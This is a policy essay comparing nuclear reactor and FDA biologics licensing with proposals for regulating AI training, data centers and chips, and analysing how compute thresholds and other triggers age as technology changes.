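The older rules assume a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core. A company with a different design had to ask for exemptions from requirements for equipment it didn't have. The NRC's newest process, Part 53, is meant to remove the need for those exemptions. It took effect on April 29, 2026, and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies can still use Parts 50 and 52, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing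 Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

In place of a particular design, Part 53 fixes safety objectives and outcomes. NRC's *Part 53* explains that applicants propose features to meet those objectives and use a systematic study of risk to support their case. The usual method is to list possible accidents, estimate how often each would happen, and work out how much harm it would do:

yearly risk = sum, over all accidents, of (chance per year × harm)

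Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years. Its first backup fails one time in 100, and its second fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the plant will lose all three power sources about once in a million years. A design that doesn't need power to cool itself could meet the same objective without either backup.

Part 53 also drops an older requirement that a safety system keep working if any one component fails. Engineers can instead show that the whole plant is safe enough, given how likely each failure is and what it would do.

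The company must still present an actual reactor to the NRC. Lawmakers could copy this approach by replacing a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP with a limit on how much a model can help someone planning an attack. But engineers have long records of how often pumps and generators fail, and no similar records exist for a newly trained model.

Part 53 covers reactors for any commercial use. One set of rules can do this because a reactor core is about as dangerous whether it supplies electricity or heat for a chemical plant. In an AI data center, by contrast, most of the danger depends on what customers do with the machines.

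### Two licenses for one vaccine

Biologics are medical products, such as vaccines, blood products and antibody drugs, that are usually made from living material. American companies once needed two FDA licenses for most biologics. The product license required evidence that the biologic was safe, pure and potent, and the establishment license covered the factory.

Under an older FDA policy statement, an applicant had to show that it could make a safe, pure and potent product in a factory before the agency would license the factory. The FDA reviewed the factory and product applications separately but issued both licenses at the same time.

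Some companies nevertheless built large factories before testing their products on patients, partly because they thought the FDA would not license a small plant. If the product failed, they could lose most of the investment. FDA guidance in the Federal Register (1995) explained that a small pilot plant could get a license if it met the usual standards. A company could sell the pilot plant's output, then move to a bigger factory after submitting data that compared the products from both. It could therefore wait for evidence from patients before making its largest investment.

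### Why the FDA merged them

The FDA first dropped the factory license for four groups of biotech products, including antibody drugs. The FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) explains that laboratories had become much better at analyzing these products, so the agency could learn more of what it needed from testing the finished drug.

The agency kept the old system for vaccines, partly because doctors give them to healthy people. It also kept the system for blood products, because a test of the finished product might miss an infectious agent, so inspectors needed to know how the factory prevented contamination.

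Congress ended the two-license system for all biologics in November 1997, and FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) carried out the change. The main reason was duplication. A blood center that wanted to change how it irradiated four products at three locations had to file twelve supplements under the old system, but could file one under the single license.

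The FDA expected smaller savings on new applications, with the number falling from 76 a year to 60 and total paperwork falling by about 10%. Industry had hoped for more. Biotech companies estimated that a package of reforms, including the first step toward a single license, would cut months from development and save millions of dollars, according to an announcement by the FDA's parent department (HHS, 1995).

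### The factory inspection that survived

Under the 1997 law, to approve a biologic, the FDA must still find that the product is safe, pure and potent and that the facility meets standards designed to keep it so. Officials moved much of the facility review from paper to an inspection before approval. A blood center, for example, no longer had to mail in its floor plans and pest control arrangements, but it had to have that information available for inspectors.

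Inspections continue after approval. The FDA later replaced a fixed two-year schedule with one based on risk, but it still has a duty to inspect, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes rule on biologic inspections*.

The 1996 rule also let a company apply for a license without owning the factory, as long as it took responsibility for meeting the standards there. Contractors no longer needed their own licenses, but they still had to follow the FDA's manufacturing rules. A similar arrangement would suit Abilene. OpenAI would be responsible for its model and for the security of the place where it trained the model, while Oracle and Crusoe would have a few direct duties that the government could enforce against them.

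In February 2026 the FDA began a program called PreCheck, which brings back some early review of drug plants without requiring a separate license for them. The FDA comments on a new plant's design before construction, checks the equipment plans, and assesses the plant before production. The owner compiles a file on the plant that later drug applications can cite, so the FDA doesn't have to review the same plant repeatedly. Each drug still needs its own approval. The FDA chose seven companies for the pilot in June.

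AI regulators could handle security the same way. Oracle could submit one file on the guards, staff access and network at Abilene, and every developer that trained there could cite it. If Microsoft replaced OpenAI in part of the campus, officials would need to examine only what had changed. The file would be useful even if nobody knew which models the campus would train, because thieves could steal any of them.

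### What AI proposals borrow

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and also discusses the FDA. Approval would attach to the model:

1. **Before training:** a developer planning to exceed a large compute threshold would need permission. It would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop, and let the regulator verify its security.
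2. **During training:** the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them.
3. **After training:** the developer would run the experiments. If the model passed, the regulator would state the conditions for its use and the safety duties that continued after release.

Trump's voluntary review covers only the period just before release. The proposal's timing is closer to the old two-step nuclear process than to a combined license, since a developer would start training before it knew all the requirements for release. This is hard to avoid because a developer may discover a new ability halfway through training, whereas the NRC has a nearly complete design before construction and can agree on tests then.

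*Certified Safe* acknowledges that it would be difficult for regulators to write a complete list of requirements, find reliable experiments for each one, and stop developers from quietly using unapproved models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection also applies, because developers change their models much more often than drug companies change a drug.

### Why a data center is a poor reactor

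The NRC knew from the start that LILCO wanted to generate nuclear power at Shoreham, and a vaccine company likewise had to name its product to get an establishment license. By contrast, Taylor County and Abilene expected Bitcoin mining when they approved Lancium's campus. The first step of a two-step license for the campus could sensibly have covered power, water and security. But a single operating license as the second step would have come too early for most of the models, because OpenAI can train dozens there during Oracle's lease. The regulator would have to review each important model separately or supervise the developer continuously.

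Because a data center can be used for many different models, a regulator learns little about them by licensing the building early, but refusing a license late also wastes less money than it would for a reactor. Shoreham had only one use, and LILCO lost nearly all of the plant's value when it couldn't operate it. If a regulator blocked a model trained at Abilene, OpenAI could use the same chips for another model the next day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the rental price assumed earlier, less than 0.5% of the campus's estimated $31.2 billion cost. A developer could lose far more than that in delayed revenue and might struggle to pay its rent, but the argument for settling everything before construction is still much weaker for models than for reactors.

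The FDA inspects vaccine factories because a dirty room can spoil a batch. An exact copy of a model's weights has the same abilities in Texas as in Abu Dhabi, so inspecting a data center's cooling system would reveal nothing about them. The developer's training process, including its data, tests and precautions against theft, is a better parallel to the vaccine factory. The FDA's 1996 reasoning suggests that regulators should keep examining that process as long as tests of the finished model can miss serious problems.

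Containment is harder to apply to AI. A reactor's most dangerous material is supposed to stay behind thick walls, and inspectors know where to find it. Medicines leave the factory, but in a limited number of bottles. In 1937, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poison used in antifreeze began killing patients, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it. As *Certified Safe* recounts, more than 100 people had died by the time the agency recovered the remaining 234 gallons. If a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep making copies while inspectors try to collect the existing ones.

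## What the cases share, and how each rule fares when technology changes

A reactor or a vaccine factory keeps its purpose for decades, so regulators can write rules for it and mostly leave them unchanged. AI rules have to work even as tenants leave data centers, workloads change overnight, and models improve faster than anyone can build a new facility. The table compares the AI rules and proposals on these points.

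| Rule, and what became of it | Target | Trigger | What officials know when the duty starts | Who bears it | Does it follow a change of workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 reporting order (revoked) | Developer and cluster | 10^26 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Training plans; location and speed of the machines | Developer; cluster owner | Each large run needs a report; the cluster report stays the same |
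| Biden's federal leases (revoked before any lease) | Facility | A lease for a site able to train a leading model | Site, power, proposed training | Leaseholder | Yes, if contracts pass the duty to each user |
| Sanders moratorium bill (not passed) | Facility | AI use at scale, or 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled equipment | Drawings and power demand | Builder | No |
| New York's order (in force) | Facility | 50 MW | The permit application | Builder | No |
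| November 2026 export rule (in force) | Chip | About 750 H100s' worth of computing for Chinese customers | Chips, site, expected customers | Exporter, then operator | Yes, if the new customer is Chinese |
| Chip Security Act (close to passing) | Chip | Export or transfer | Approved location | Commerce would decide | No, though a new user may count as a transfer |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Model | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Planned compute | Developer | Yes |
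| State laws (one in force, two from January 2027) | Developer | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Size of the run, last year's revenue | Developer | Yes |
| June 2026 order (lifted after 18 days) | Model | A reported way around the safeguards | How the finished model behaves | Anthropic | Yes, on any machine |
| MIRI's treaty (proposal only) | Cluster and model | 16 H100s; 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Registered chips and declared work | Governments, owners and developers | Yes, through inspection |

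More of these rules have ended for political reasons than because technology made them obsolete. Trump revoked both of Biden's orders, and Commerce lifted the Anthropic order after a deal. Europe's threshold has lasted long enough that better chips or methods could realistically make it useless.

Duties on a data center or a chip start early, when officials know little, and mostly stay with the hardware when the work moves elsewhere, while duties on a developer apply wherever it trains models.

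Most of the triggers are proxies for how dangerous a model is. As technology changes, a proxy may cover more and more harmless projects or leave out dangerous ones, and a fixed threshold for training compute does both at once.

### Less compute for the same ability

Developers need less compute each year to train a model with a given ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the amount falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold and a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an older estimate of two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate, which measures how quickly developers reproduce an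 ability that some model already has.

The estimates vary widely because researchers rarely know how much compute was used to train a private model, and because models soon become too capable for the tests used to compare them. Ho concedes that one of his own papers wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods, an error that might have inflated its growth rate as much as ninefold. He finds a tenfold yearly gain a little hard to believe. It would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs.

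Better training data and distillation probably each explain part of the gain. The EU's count of training compute partly leaves out distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers another possible explanation. It attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. If newer methods follow this pattern, small developers gain less from them than the headline figures suggest, and compute thresholds will last longer. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper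 extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

Efficiency gains weaken every trigger based on an amount of computing, whether in FLOP, chips or megawatts. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that regulators will have to keep lowering their thresholds. MIRI, where Barnett works, has proposed a treaty that would restrict research for this reason. Location checks would still show where a chip is, and capability tests would still work however little compute went into the model.

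### One threshold after three years

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a year when the largest training run is exactly that size. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, the threshold ages like this:

| Years later | Largest run (FLOP) | FLOP to match the first model, falling 2× a year | Falling 6× a year | Falling 10× a year |
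|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

After three years the threshold is less than 1% of the largest run, so it covers many models far behind the leaders. It also misses new models as capable as the one that originally worried the legislature. At the start, a developer with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would have needed about eight years to train such a model. Three years later, the same developer would need a year at the slowest rate in the table, 13 days at the middle rate and 3 days at the fastest.

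The legislature would have to raise the threshold by a factor of 125 to cover only the leaders, but lower it by a factor of 216, at the middle rate, to keep covering the original ability. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of 27,000.

This helps explain a dispute in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's threshold and ease the burden on local companies. Barnett wants thresholds to fall. Both positions are reasonable, because France and Germany are thinking of a threshold meant to identify the leading developers, and Barnett is thinking of one meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

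The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is growing. Epoch AI had identified 33 by the middle of 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

The example treats both trends as steady, which they aren't. It also treats the first model as equally dangerous three years later, though by then software companies may have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit.

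### More computing after the first stage of training

According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can also use more compute after training by letting the model reason longer about each question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives compute used in the long first stage of training as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, since these other uses of compute have become more important.

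The EU and the three American states count later training by the same developer, so their laws cover reinforcement learning, but it makes the count harder for an outsider to check. When Epoch AI converts training compute into cost, it assumes that chips run at 15 to 35% of top speed in the first stage of training and only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. A cloud company that knows only the chip-hours could therefore estimate a FLOP total that is several times too high or too low.

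Training by reinforcement learning also looks different, because the model spends most of its time producing attempts, much as it would when answering users. In one run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A classifier that learned to recognize older training runs may well mistake this for answering users. Inspectors under MIRI's treaty would have the same trouble, since the treaty allows running existing models but restricts training.

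The rules mostly don't cover the computing a model does when it is used. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that all three base their triggers on training compute and none attaches a duty to this later computing. A developer can let a model run a hundred times longer on each question without adding to the training compute that these triggers count.

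Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6 times in a year. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Regulators who counted only chips would have missed more than a third of the increase in agent capacity, measured in doublings.

Few people can afford to run a model for hours on one problem, which gives some protection at first. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given ability this way falls quickly.

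A megawatt limit covers both training and use, as does the November export rule, which counts all the computing power a data center supplies to a Chinese customer. Company-level triggers also work well when technology changes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A trigger based on total research spending would include those experiments, whereas the EU's count leaves out the failed and exploratory ones.

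### One training run at several sites

Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, according to the company's own paper, which *Multicluster training* cites. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

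Much larger networks look possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a ten-gigawatt training run is technically feasible across 23 sites near existing gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each site would draw more than 400 megawatts on average, so New York's 50-megawatt limit would still cover them all. But an official looking at one site would see less than a twentieth of the run.

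As of December 2025, the largest training runs over the ordinary internet, on machines that belong to many different people, had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional runs. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the largest conventional runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organizers will struggle to assemble enough machines. Still, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold, without using a large data center. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit what a rule can achieve if enforcing it depends on finding large data centers.

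Linking data centers weakens triggers that apply to each location separately, such as the one in New York's order and the original cluster trigger in Biden's order. It does not affect a trigger based on total training compute, because a developer has to add up the compute used at every site. The November export rule also remains fairly effective, since it treats data centers that share work over a network as one.

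A register of facilities could remain useful if it recorded who used each site and which sites worked together. The number of entries would also be manageable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power with only 86 sites. A government that could demand records ought to be able to cover a larger share.

### More computing per chip and per megawatt

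The same Epoch AI page reports that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical capacity every ten months since the middle of that year. If both trends hold, computing per megawatt doubles roughly every 23 months, or nearly triples in three years. (The two records may belong to different sites, so this is only a rough rate.)

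A 20-megawatt site with equipment like that in the first two buildings at Abilene could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days. With equipment three years newer, it would take about 40 days. Sites below the limits in the Sanders bill and New York's pending bill could therefore do far more computing in 2029 than today with the same power demand.

The number of chips is no steadier a measure. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth faster than in the previous quarter. BIS avoids this problem by measuring total performance.

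Faster hardware has the opposite effect on thresholds for training runs, because more models exceed them. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so each of those runs would exceed the EU's threshold. An official who approved the Wisconsin site would be approving enough capacity to train thousands of such models a year, most of which would probably be unremarkable by then.

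Faster chips do not affect location checks or tests of a model's abilities. Megawatts also remain a good trigger for protecting the grid.

### Open and copied weights

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October. If officials find a dangerous hacking skill in a leading closed model, they may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

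Barnett cites estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. If a government ordered a developer to destroy weights it had kept private, nobody could prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

Publishing a model's weights weakens almost every later control, including recalls and the duties in the state laws. A megawatt threshold also does not cover someone running the model on a few servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, but agrees that the developer has lost control of the weights.

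Publication does not affect duties that begin before it, such as notices of large training runs, protection against theft and tests before release. A limit on training would still work against new models, at least until better methods made smaller runs sufficient.

Barnett ranks these problems by how easily a government could reverse them. Undoing the creation or release of a dangerous model, or progress in training methods, is almost impossible. Finding chips that have spread widely is difficult. Weak monitoring inside a data center is reversible. The ranking is consistent with Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that people can correct, and it supports strict duties before developers train or release a model, even though officials know little then.

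How strict the rules should be depends on how broadly one defines a dangerous model. Barnett's definition includes any model that someone could modify to give substantial help in building a harmful one. A regulator who applied this definition literally might have to stop a lot of useful work.

### Ways to keep a trigger current

The simplest remedy is to let a regulator change the number, but this can be slow. In Europe, the Commission can revise its threshold without reopening the law, and it planned to brief member countries on an update in September 2025. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still had not committed to a change, though tens more models were due to cross the threshold within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory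 threshold a looming test*. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 in July.

A regulator that does act has to choose a threshold, and experts disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, progress would cover that thousandfold range in only three years, so even a well-chosen threshold would soon be out of date.

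**Triggers tied to the state of the art** adjust automatically. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's 2025 list was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A trigger at a tenth of that would have covered six of the 25 models with a compute figure, while the EU's threshold covered all 25. Eight more models had no usable estimate, and estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider could not run such a system from public information. A regulator could run one by collecting confidential notices and announcing a new number each January, which would also spare developers from guessing at their competitors' plans.

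Such a trigger is good for finding the leaders, but it stops covering a model when rivals pull ahead, even if the model is as dangerous as before. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a 12-month threshold and acknowledges that this has problems too. It recommends that any legal definition of the frontier be easy to change.

**Tests of ability** do not depend on how much compute went into a model. But they come too late to prevent the model's creation, and their results depend on how long it may think and which tools it has. A model that fails to find a software flaw in ten minutes might find it in ten hours, and next year ten hours may cost as little as ten minutes does now. A regulator would need to set the time and tools allowed, and repeat the test when those conditions change.

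Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, propose looking instead at a model's training data and intended use. They compare a careful driver in a slow-moving large truck with a teenager driving a small car at 90 miles an hour. The small car is more dangerous, but a rule based on weight would miss that. They would keep compute as one possible reason to examine a model more closely.

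Training data has an advantage as a trigger because a developer largely knows what it will train on before it starts, and a collection of virus sequences remains just as worrying when methods improve. Biden's order used biological data as a trigger. Intended use is a weaker guide for a general-purpose model because its developer cannot list what millions of customers will do with it.

**Company-level triggers** work best for linked sites and for computing after training, because they cover the whole business. But they can miss newcomers. The $1 billion research trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest might have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

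Efficiency is a bigger problem for spending and revenue triggers in the long run. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, a company could match the model from a $140 million training run for about $650,000 three years later. That company could be far below any spending or revenue trigger, and lowering the dollar amount would not help, because thousands of ordinary businesses spend that much.

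### Who pays when rules change after financing

Investors commit money before they know which rules will apply. The first loss from a new rule falls on different people depending on what the rule stops:

| New rule | Who loses first | What can limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A halt on construction | Investors and builder | An exemption for work already under way |
| A ban on certain customers | Data center operator | Finding another customer |
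| A test or waiting period before training | Developer | Using the chips for other work |
| A block on a released model | Developer and its users | Notice, and other models to switch to |

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, or $4.8 million a day, and a new law makes it wait 30 days before a large training run. If the chips sit idle, the developer spends $144 million on rent and gets nothing for it. If it uses them to serve users in the meantime, most of the rented capacity still earns some revenue. In either case, the data center's investors lose little as long as the developer can pay the rent.

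Contracts largely settle in advance who pays for new rules. Under a typical long lease, the tenant owes rent whether or not it can use the machines as planned. A change-in-law clause can assign the cost of new rules to the tenant or the landlord, or let one of them end the lease. Lenders will usually prefer that the tenant pay, which protects investors from most rules on models and leaves the cost with the company that can change the models. But this protection depends on the tenant's ability to pay, and a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could fail if a rule cut off its main source of revenue.

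The landlord might then find another tenant. SpaceX, which built data centers for its own AI, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Other customers exist, since the leading developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But new tenants would be harder to find if a rule affected every leading developer in the same month, because all of them would be trying to give up capacity at once.

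Exemptions for existing facilities move the risk from investors to the public. The Sanders bill would let working data centers keep operating, and the Chip Security Act would exempt chips already installed. The exempt share shrinks as the industry grows. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been rising about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, if nobody retired old chips, those installed before a new rule would make up roughly 40% of total computing power after one year and 6% after three. But Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, enough for many dangerous training runs.

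A permanent exemption also encourages builders who expect a rule to finish, or at least file their applications, before it arrives. A deadline for compliance is usually better. Europe gave older models until August 2027 to comply, and the November export rule gave operators 90 days. For hardware, the deadline could fall when owners would replace their chips anyway, which would spare them most of the cost.

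Governments have sometimes gone further and promised investors in mines or power plants that later laws would not apply to them. A promise like that would be a mistake for an AI data center. At Abilene, it might have kept officials from applying new laws to the site for the fifteen years of Oracle's lease.

The public also carries some financial risk. A utility may build power lines for a campus that closes early, and unless the owner has agreed to minimum payments, other customers will probably cover the remaining cost through their bills. Those payments belong in the first power contract, because the utility knows the size of the connection from the start.

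To accommodate rules on models, a permit or lease could require its holder from the start to accept later safety laws and pass them on to every tenant. Lenders would charge for the uncertainty, but they would charge less if the permit or lease also guaranteed reasonable notice and let the chips keep doing work that the new law allowed.
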